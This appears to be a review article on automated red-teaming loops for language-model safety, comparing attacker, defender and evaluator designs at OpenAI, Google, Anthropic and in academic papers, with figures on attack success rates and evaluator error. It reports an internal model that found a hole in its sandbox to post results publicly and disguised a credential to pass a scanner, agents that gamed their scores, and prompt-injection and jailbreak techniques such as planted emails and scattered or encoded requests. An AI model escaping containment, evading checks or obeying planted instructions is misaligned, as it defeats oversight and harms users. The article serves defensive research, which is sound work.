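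Several systems now combine memory with retraining. *EvoDefense* (2026) stores examples from its defence loop and periodically retrains a guard on the best of them. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), Mao, Qu and colleagues update both an agent's written safety guidance and its weights. They argue that a weak model may not follow guidance, and that safety stored only in weights is hard to move to another model. The first point fits the ignored warnings in EvoSafety's Steer mode. Their method raised a small Qwen agent's refusal rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, from 29.0% to 83.8%, and slightly improved its performance on ordinary tasks in another benchmark.

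Developers who already run a loop would probably do best to add a new attack to memory the day it appears and retrain a small guard on the accumulated attacks later. The memory entry covers close copies of the attack and is easy to remove if it causes needless refusals. Retraining protects better against variants, but the protection is still incomplete. In *DARWIN* (2026), which trained a guard against a growing pool of attack strategies, the success rate of unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 54% to 26% as the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies.

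## How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run the loop on deployed systems

Most systems described so far train small open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the same roles to protect their public products, but none of their published accounts describes co-training. The companies mostly work in separate rounds of attack and training, as MART did. Researchers at Anthropic have also begun to automate designing the training.

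| Programme | Attacker | Defender | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Atlas browser agent | A frontier model that learns by reinforcement learning | The agent and the safeguards around it | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Automated search methods | Gemini itself | A program that checks the agent's actions |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers | A model with descriptions of known jailbreaks | Separate classifiers | Written rules, which fix the label of each training example |
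| Anthropic, automated researchers | Fixed tests from public benchmarks | Small open models | The benchmarks' scoring methods |

### OpenAI: an attacker that sees the agent's reasoning

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. One of the most serious risks it faces is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model the company trained to find such attacks before outsiders do.

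Before committing to an attack, this attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. This feedback gives the attacker much more information than a pass or a fail. Outsiders can't get it, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

The resulting attacks can steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

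OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users when the post appeared in December 2025. Staff also use records of the attacks to find where to improve the monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

OpenAI still uses human red-teamers, but its automated attacker has found strategies that appeared in neither their work nor outside reports. The company can also feed techniques from real attacks into the loop, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend for AdvGRPO. As a last check, the agent should ask the user for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email.

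The post gives no success rates, so we can't tell how much safer the agent became. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI keeps the attacker from settling on a few strategies, as the attacker in AdvGRPO did. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Google: a check on actions, and a misleading static test

Google DeepMind published figures for a similar programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked Gemini while it was using tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker plants text that Gemini will retrieve, and succeeds if Gemini then sends the user's private data to the attacker.

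A program can check this without a judge model, because the data either appears in the right function call or doesn't. If *x* is the planted text, *u* the user's conversation and *d* the private data, the attacker looks for:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u, d, x), d)\big]$$

*M* is Gemini's output, and *A* is 1 if the output contains the right call and 0 otherwise. The average runs over many conversations, so the same text has to work on users the attacker knows nothing about. Finding a highly successful text for the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

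The strict check makes the search harder because a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. The researchers therefore gave some of their methods a graded signal, such as how closely the output resembled the intended call.

To build training data, Google generated varied conversations and inserted thousands of successful attacks. It had Gemini itself write good answers to learn from by adding a warning to the prompt, much as MART had used a safety instruction. A second model discarded any answer that still followed the planted text. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and with additional reinforcement learning.

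The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each method's best attack, in percent. TAP and Actor-Critic refine attacks in plain language, while Beam Search adds meaningless tokens.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
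| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the table only if they mean percentage points, since the mean attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Beam Search accounts for 60% of that fall. Against the two plain-language methods, the mean fell only from about 91% to 62%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training from the other differences between the two generations of Gemini. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to plain-language attacks, because a model that follows instructions better may also be better at following instructions planted by an attacker.

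When the researchers reused attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, even though the test used five tools absent from the training data. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without attacks aimed at it. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO also report most of their results on ready-made attacks.

In the hardest case, TAP with the calendar, a warning in the prompt lowered the ASR more than the training did. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information cut the ASR to 10.8%, and the same warning cut it to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning could stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues think the warning may be too closely fitted to their test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call.

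Google's staff found the first successful injections by hand, but they could not keep up with model development. In the automated version, they still choose the tools, the kinds of private data and the definition of a successful attack. The final tests used the same attack methods that had produced the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against other methods is therefore unknown, and they recommend further safeguards outside the model.

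### Anthropic: separate classifiers as the defender

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI used written principles to train the assistant itself. The safeguard instead uses written rules to generate training data for two separate models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the assistant writes it and can cut it off partway.

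The rules list kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. Anthropic has a model without refusal training write requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Nobody has to label these examples, because the instruction that produced each one determines its class. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. The attacker, a model whose weights stay fixed, generates further attacks from descriptions of such techniques. Outside contractors supplied ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

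Anthropic then invited 405 testers to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (the range is roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

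That result is weak evidence about a usable product, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The testers also exposed a weakness in the grading, in which a language model counted expected details. The best reports mostly got points through reward hacking by the testers, who made the question more innocent or drew out very long answers. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

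A revised version, with rules about chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, while increasing refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. However, human testers never targeted this version.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the two-classifier design by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the assistant answer in a code that only made sense when read with the prompt. To catch these attacks, they built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It takes more compute to run, so they added a lightweight first check that passes it only suspicious exchanges.

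The final system first checks traffic with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe takes almost no extra compute and tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. But it depends on the internals of one model, so replacing that model would presumably require a new probe. EvoSafety's helper works from text alone, so it doesn't have this limitation.

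In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
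| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the claim that the final system is the most robust is less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three systems that read the prompt and answer together had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. This is better evidence for the exchange classifier, though the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

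Cunningham and colleagues also compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own measurement of the older design, 0.073%, is a fairer baseline. Compared with that, refusals fell by about a third.

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage version had also passed its bounty test, but experts outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic also had versions of the system tested by the British and American governments' AI institutes and by FAR.AI, a research organisation. People wrote the rules, supplied harmless text and did the most demanding tests, while models produced nearly all the training examples.

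### Automating the researcher

Someone still has to decide how to train a model once a weakness is found. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that does some of this work with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested the idea on ten problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception.

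For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. A separate program scored each trained model by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed on each benchmark:

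$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve scores on all of them. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an overall score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.33.

The best methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But general ability may have suffered. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be chance, and in five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability missed this because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It also didn't cover over-refusal, although the researchers screened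 for that in later runs on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

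The agents had a large advantage because they could test and improve their ideas, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas. The scoring added to the humans' disadvantage, since an idea that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to call it a direct comparison.

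In a second, fairer experiment, agents in 30 new runs started from a human idea, which they could improve. These runs did about as well as 30 runs without one. Current agents may not need a researcher to choose their starting point, but they still depend on human research, because agents in both groups read the same published literature and often settled on a method from it. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, 98% of the proposals followed the approach of a single earlier paper.

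People chose the ten problems and wrote the rules, which banned copying from stronger models and training on benchmark data. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting each benchmark. A monitoring model checked the agents' code, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most involved rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

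The last experiment was the closest to production training. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the difference in behaviour between the two versions is probably larger than the difference in their scores.

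### From single answers to sequences of actions

Anthropic's classifiers improved when they could read an answer beside its prompt. But a prompt and its answer show too little of what an agent does over hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website.

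In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that safety checks also have to assess the outcome that a whole sequence of actions is leading to.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue, so a person is again the evaluator in the hardest cases.

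OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Because the test covered only known failures, it can't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind.

Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

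## What the cases still need from people, and how far the evaluator can be trusted

OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on people to test their safeguards and to settle the hardest cases. The research systems seem to need much less human work, and Tan and colleagues claim "near-zero manual annotation" for TriPlay-RL. But most of these systems avoid new annotation by reusing old judgements from people or from models that had learned from people. The quality of those judgements matters most late in training, because once few attacks truly succeed, the evaluator's mistakes can become the attacker's main source of reward.

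### What people supplied

| System | Seeds | Written rules | Evaluator | Source of the evaluator's labels | Final checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | None; the attacker wrote its own questions | A prompt for the attacker | A classifier based on Gopher | People | Comparison with attacks written by people |
| MART | About 2,400 prompts written by people | A safety instruction for the defender | Two reward models from Meta | People | Human ratings of the answers |
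| Self-RedTeam | 26,000 synthetic requests from WildJailbreak | Instructions for each role | WildGuard | Mostly GPT-4 | Public benchmarks and other classifiers |
| AdvGame | Plain requests from WildJailbreak | Detailed scoring instructions, with examples | A general-purpose Qwen or Llama model | None made for this task | Public benchmarks, scored by GPT-4o |
| TriPlay-RL | 200 requests from HarmBench | Nine hand-designed disguise techniques and definitions of three kinds of answer | A Qwen3 model trained in the loop | A vote among ready-made safety models | A test set of 3,000 answers, checked by experts |
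| AdvGRPO | Harmful and harmless requests | Scoring instructions | GPT-4.1 | None made for this task | Public benchmarks |
| EvoSafety | Requests, plus skills extracted from published jailbreaks | Criteria for accepting a skill | Qwen3Guard | Inherited with the classifier | Public benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as a second judge |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Requests written by a model | Lists of content to block and to allow | The rules themselves | None; the rules fix each label | Thousands of hours of attacks by human testers |

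TriPlay-RL has the shortest list of seeds, but its designers also put a lot of knowledge into the nine techniques, giving the attacker a name, a description and a worked example for each. The evaluator's instructions refer to a risk-control policy and define an unsafe answer as one that is "risky or sensitive". This definition is broad, since an answer about suicide or ethnic conflict can be sensitive without doing any harm. In their conclusion, Tan and colleagues say the method works "without extensive manual labeling", which is a fairer description than "near-zero".

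In AdvGame, whether a request counts as harmful depends entirely on its seed's label in WildJailbreak, not on the judge. When the seed is labelled harmful, the judge is instructed to reward deflection however innocent the request looks, and one example in its instructions is a question about baking a chocolate cake. If a harmless seed is mislabelled as harmful, the defender learns to deflect a harmless question, and nothing in the loop corrects the error.

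The scoring instructions also contain a choice that developers might want to reconsider. An informative answer that leaks "minor operational details" scores 6 or 7 out of 10, more than a flat refusal, so the defender learns to give such answers to harmful requests rather than refuse. Paulus and colleagues, rather than labellers, made this choice when they wrote the scale.

### Was the annotation removed or inherited?

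Self-RedTeam's training run needs no new labels, because the WildGuard classifier scores every exchange. Han, Rao and colleagues (2024), who introduced the classifier in *WildGuard*, took most of its training labels from GPT-4 and had people label a separate test set. OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4, so Self-RedTeam still depends indirectly on earlier human judgements. A mistake in how GPT-4 classifies harm can therefore pass through WildGuard into the defender without any new human judgement.

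The seeds have a similar history. Models wrote the requests in WildJailbreak, but the disguised versions use tactics taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. Two of the researchers behind Self-RedTeam, Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi, also helped create WildJailbreak and WildGuard. This isn't improper, but the seeds, the evaluator and two of the main benchmarks probably share one idea of what counts as harmful, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence that the idea is right.

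So these methods mostly rely on human labels collected for earlier work. They still reduce annotation work, because one set of labels can serve any number of training runs. The reduction is smaller when developers want to change the standard of harm, because a classifier like WildGuard then needs new labels. AdvGame's judge and Anthropic's classifiers instead start from written rules, which are easy to edit.

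In the earlier *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead collected fresh labels. They started without a classifier for the failure they were looking for. They sampled a wide range of the target model's outputs, had people label them, trained a classifier on the labels, and then trained an attacker against the classifier. To find prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods, they had people label 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither.

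Tan and colleagues correctly object that the labelling stage keeps Casper and colleagues' method from being fully automatic, but that stage is also the method's main strength. It lets the classifier learn from outputs of the model it will be used on, under a definition chosen for the purpose. TriPlay-RL replaces the human labellers with a panel of safety models. The panel is far cheaper to use, but the models' standards come from earlier training on other models' answers.

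### When most of the rewards are mistakes

An evaluator can look accurate and still give a misleading signal. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The attacker sends 1,000 attacks and earns a reward for each answer the evaluator flags.

If half of the 1,000 attacks truly succeed, the evaluator flags 450 of the 500 harmful answers and 25 of the 500 harmless ones, so 25 of the 475 rewards are false. If the defender improves and only 2% of the attacks succeed, the evaluator flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of the 67 rewards are false.

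| True success rate | Rewards for harmful answers | Rewards for harmless answers | Share of rewards that are false | Success rate the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% | 6.7% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |

Write *p* for the true success rate, *t* for the share of harmful answers that the evaluator catches and *f* for the share of harmless answers that it flags. The false share of the rewards is:

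$$\frac{f(1-p)}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

With these error rates, false rewards outnumber true ones once *p* drops below about 5.3%. The evaluator's error rates haven't changed, but it now scores far more harmless answers, so it has far more chances to flag one by mistake.

Three things can make the problem worse. First, the attacker adapts, so it will drift towards prompts that produce false alarms. If it finds prompts whose harmless answers the evaluator flags 20% of the time, then at a true success rate of 2%, 1,000 answers produce 196 false rewards and 18 true ones. Second, GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when it is the only one in its group, and late in training a lone success is usually a false alarm. Third, the defender loses reward for each harmless answer the evaluator flags, so it learns to avoid such answers. That could be one cause of over-refusal, in addition to the seeds and the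 reward.

A false-alarm rate of 5% may be too pessimistic for a good judge. In Paulus and colleagues' final tests, GPT-4o judged only 1.2% of the trained Qwen defender's answers to WildGuardTest's disguised requests harmful. Unless GPT-4o is more likely to flag harmless answers than harmful ones, its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 1.2%. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and a true success rate of 2%, about 10 of 28 rewards would be false, which is still a noisy signal but much better than at 5%.

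Missed harm is harder to notice than false alarms. Suppose the defender has drifted towards harmful answers that the evaluator accepts, so that 10% of attacks succeed but the evaluator catches only 22% of the harmful answers. Out of 1,000 attacks, it flags 22 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones, and reports a success rate of 6.7%. It reports the same rate when 2% of attacks succeed and it catches nearly all of them. From the reported rate alone, developers can't tell a safe defender from one that has learned to get past the evaluator.

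### What human ratings showed in MART

MART is one of the few cases in which researchers had people rate answers before and after training, so it offers a test of whether an evaluator's error rates stay constant. If they do, the reported rate is:

$$f + (t - f)\,p$$

Since *t* − *f* can't be greater than 1, the reported rate can't fall by more percentage points than the true rate does. But it apparently did in MART, where the violation rate on the held-out prompts fell by 26.6 points according to the reward model but by only 9.2 according to human raters.

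Either the reward model's error rates changed as the defender's answers changed, or the human raters were much worse than the reward model at recognising violations. The first seems more likely, because the reward model also rated answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as safer than people did. It may score fluent, careful-sounding answers too highly, and MART's defender was learning to write such answers. On Anthropic's prompts it rated answers as less safe than people did, so no single correction would fix the scores.

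Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In Anthropic's 2022 collection, reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. A developer checking an evaluator therefore needs several people to read each answer, and should expect some cases to stay unsettled.

### The same model, scored by two teams

Comparing scores for a model that nobody has retrained also shows how much depends on the evaluator. Liu and colleagues (in the June 2025 version of their paper) and Paulus and colleagues both tested the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and the same abliterated copy of it. Both teams started from a set of safety tests published by the research institute Ai2, but Paulus and colleagues replaced its judge with GPT-4o. The first four rows give ASR and the last gives benign compliance, all in percent.

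| Benchmark | Llama, Liu and colleagues | Llama, Paulus and colleagues | Abliterated, Liu and colleagues | Abliterated, Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 25.8 | 25.0 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 67.5 | 58.6 | 99.1 | 88.0 |
| DAN | 53.3 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 84.3 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 22.3 | 29.7 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 94.0 | 84.4 | 98.8 | 84.8 |

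The weights are the same, so the differences must come from the judging, the prompts or the settings for generating answers. Paulus and colleagues report lower ASRs on WildJailbreak and DAN but higher ones on WildGuardTest, and the two teams nearly agree on HarmBench, so neither team's scoring is consistently stricter. No constant would convert one paper's scores into the other's, and a gap of ten points between two defences from different papers may not reflect a real difference between them.

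A change measured within one paper should be more reliable, since the same judge scores the model before and after training. This mostly holds for Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | ASR before and after, Liu and colleagues | Relative fall | ASR before and after, Paulus and colleagues | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 27.8 → 16.1 | 42% | 31.6 → 16.8 | 47% |
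| WildJailbreak attacks | 86.4 → 48.9 | 43% | 69.6 → 41.1 | 41% |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 43% | 36.3 → 36.3 | 0% |

The first two rows support Self-RedTeam's results, since a competing team with a different judge found almost the same relative improvement. On DAN, however, one team found a fall of 43% and the other found none.

The two teams may have tested different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved from different runs or stages of training. Paulus and colleagues used a Qwen checkpoint that Self-RedTeam's makers supplied, and first published their comparison in December 2025. The 22.2% comes from the final version of Liu and colleagues' paper in 2026. That figure may also be an average over several checkpoints. The DAN scores in the AdvGame paper are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test of 300 prompts, and no whole number of prompts out of 300 gives 22.2%. But a very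 different checkpoint should have changed the other two rows as well.

Different definitions of success would explain the pattern better. Paulus and colleagues changed the Ai2 tests to measure whether an answer is harmful instead of whether the model refused. The change makes sense for AdvGame, whose defender learns to deflect, because a test for refusals would count many of its safe answers as failures. Liu and colleagues' paper is less clear. It defines ASR as the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, but it also groups DAN with benchmarks whose prompts are already labelled, so that a classifier only has to detect refusals. If Liu and colleagues did count refusals on DAN, a defender could improve its score by refusing prompts it had previously answered harmlessly, which would not change its score on a test for harm.

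Chance in the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error of a 36.3% rate on 300 prompts is only 2.8 points. The judge can also detect improvement on DAN, where the rate for AdvGame's own Qwen defender fell from 36.3% to 10.3%. An exact tie between the original and the trained model is a little suspicious and could be a copying mistake. Running one checkpoint through both sets of tests would settle the question. Until someone does, Self-RedTeam's gain on DAN is unconfirmed, but its gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak look reliable.

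### Cross-checks and votes

The second evaluator's agreement on those two benchmarks makes it unlikely that Self-RedTeam's defender merely learned WildGuard's quirks. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' own cross-checks, because the second team had no stake in a good result.

The evaluators are less independent than their names suggest. WildGuard was trained mostly on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4o scored AdvGame's final tests, GPT-4.1 was used to train AdvGRPO and was the second judge for EvoSafety, and GPT-5.2 judged TriPlay-RL's attacker. If OpenAI's models share a blind spot, it could affect all of these systems. A more useful cross-check would pair a judge from another company with a sample of human ratings.

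Voting among evaluators, as in TriPlay-RL's panel, has the same weakness. If three evaluators have the error rates from the earlier example and err independently, a majority vote flags only 0.7% of harmless answers. At a true success rate of 2%, about 7 of 27 rewards are then false, down from 49 of 67. But if half of each evaluator's false alarms come from answers that all three misjudge, the vote can't remove those, and about 26 of 46 rewards are false. Adding more evaluators may achieve little when their errors overlap like this. Developers can measure the overlap by having people label a few hundred answers and counting how often the evaluators are wrong together.

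### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Comparing two answers side by side made AdvGame's defender much safer than scoring each answer separately did. It also avoids false alarms in the strict sense, because the judge only picks the better answer. But the underlying problem remains, since late in training both answers to most attacks are safe, and the judge's choice then depends on style or chance.

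Under DPO, the model always gains by pushing the winner and the loser further apart, even if the judge's reason for preferring the winner was a bad one. The version called AdvGame-IPO-MD uses a loss that aims for a fixed gap instead. In its standard form, with Δ again standing for the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training, the loss is:

$$L = \left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

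Widening the gap beyond 1/(2β) increases the loss, which should limit how far training can follow a mistaken preference. The method can also handle a judge whose preferences don't fit on a single scale, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The change made little difference on Qwen. HarmBench ASR was 4.7% with either loss. On WildJailbreak it was 7.8% with the fixed gap and 8.5% with DPO, and on DAN it was 13.0% and 10.3%. Either the judge had few consistent biases to exploit or the runs were too short for the biases to matter. GPT-4o, which scored these tests, might also share some of the judge's biases.

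### How much a small human audit can find

People can check an evaluator without labelling the whole training set if they choose the right answers to read. False alarms take little work to find. In the example with a true success rate of 2%, a person who read only the 67 flagged answers would find that 49 were harmless. Developers could repeat this check during a run and stop training the attacker, or change the evaluator, when false rewards begin to outnumber true ones.

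People have to read more answers to find harm that the evaluator missed, because it is among the answers the evaluator accepted. The two cases that report a success rate of 6.7% show what people can and can't learn from a sample of 40 accepted answers.

| True success rate | Harmful answers among the 933 accepted | Chance that a sample of 40 contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 8% |
| 10% | 78 | 97% |

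So 40 answers are enough to expose an evaluator that misses most of the harm, which is the failure that matters most, but far too few to measure a small error rate. If the evaluator is right about all 40, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

The sample has to come from the end of the run, unlike the one in TriPlay-RL's expert-checked test. Reading the 67 flagged answers and 40 accepted ones would probably take one person a few hours, or a small group a little longer if several people rate each answer. That is little work compared with a training run. It also fits Tan and colleagues' own advice that automated safety mechanisms should complement human oversight, not replace it.

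## Whether self-generated attacks keep pace with new methods

Auditing an evaluator shows whether it scores the loop's attacks correctly. It doesn't show how the defender would handle attacks that the loop never produced, and outside attackers have no reason to stick to the ones it did. Researchers often report that a defender resists "unseen" attacks, but they may mean any of three things:

- The loop's own attacker wrote new prompts, and few of them worked.
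- The researchers left some published attack methods out of training, and few of those worked on the finished defender.
- Other people invented new methods after training had ended, and few of those worked either.

Self-generated attacks keep pace with new methods only if the defenders trained on them can resist attacks invented later. Most papers test defenders against the attacker used in training and against known methods. Defenders do well against their own attackers and usually improve against known methods, by anything from a few per cent to more than 80%. There is very little evidence on how they handle attacks invented later.

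Testing a defender on known attack methods is a poor substitute for testing it on later ones, because known methods can influence the defender even if the training loop never uses them. PAIR, GCG and the DAN jailbreaks, three of the most common tests, were public in 2023. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the models that most of these systems train, came out in 2024, so their makers had time to prepare for all three. The loop's designers also knew about these methods when they wrote the attacker's instructions.

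### Beating one attacker and not another

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) separates a defender's results against its own attacker from its results against other methods unusually clearly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks and gave these to the attacker, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The attacker analysed its failures, revised its strategies and periodically trained on its successes. The defender started as RR, a model that earlier researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. After each round, Wang and colleagues trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had succeeded, starting again from the original RR so that it would forget less.

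The table gives ASR in percent. Against the loop's own attacker, a request counts as a success if any of eight attempts works.

| Attack | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own attacker, newest version | 73 | 4 | 7 |
| Six familiar kinds of prompt, average | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, left out of training | 100 | 96 | 38 |

Wang and colleagues call the first row "unseen attacks" because the prompts are new. By that measure, one round of training almost solved the problem, but the Simple Adaptive Attack, a published automated method, still succeeded 96% of the time.

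The second round shows the opposite mismatch. The defender's update barely changed the success rate of the loop's own attacker, whose newest version succeeded on 9% of requests before the update and 7% after it. But the update cut the success rate of the Simple Adaptive Attack by more than half. In both rounds, therefore, the defender's success against the loop's own attacker was a poor predictor of its success against the other method.

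The 100% in the last row probably overstates the danger. Wang and colleagues scored this attack with a fixed rule, which produced that figure, and with a language model, by whose scoring the original defender resisted most of the attempts. The original defender sometimes produced unreadable text, which a simple rule could easily misclassify as compliance, so part of the later fall may only mean that the defender had learned to refuse in proper sentences. The other four methods left out of training succeeded less than 4% of the time from the start, so there was little room for improvement.

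The effect on over-refusal is unknown because the training data included XSTest. Average general ability hardly changed, although the score on school maths problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

### Results on methods from outside the loop

The next table gives results for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO on off-distribution attacks, meaning attacks that their own loops did not generate. In PAIR and TAP, a second model keeps revising a readable prompt in response to the target's answers. X-Teaming does something similar over a whole conversation. AutoDAN and GCG search for prompts automatically, and GCG's results look like strings of meaningless characters. The DAN and HarmBench rows use ready-made prompts.

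| System and defender | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 88.0% | 80.0% | 9% |
| | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| | AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 39% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 84% |
| | TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 80% |
| | GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 59% |
| | DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 72% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 9.1% | 79% |
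| | TAP | 49.0% | 12.8% | 74% |
| | GCG | 42.8% | 24.4% | 43% |
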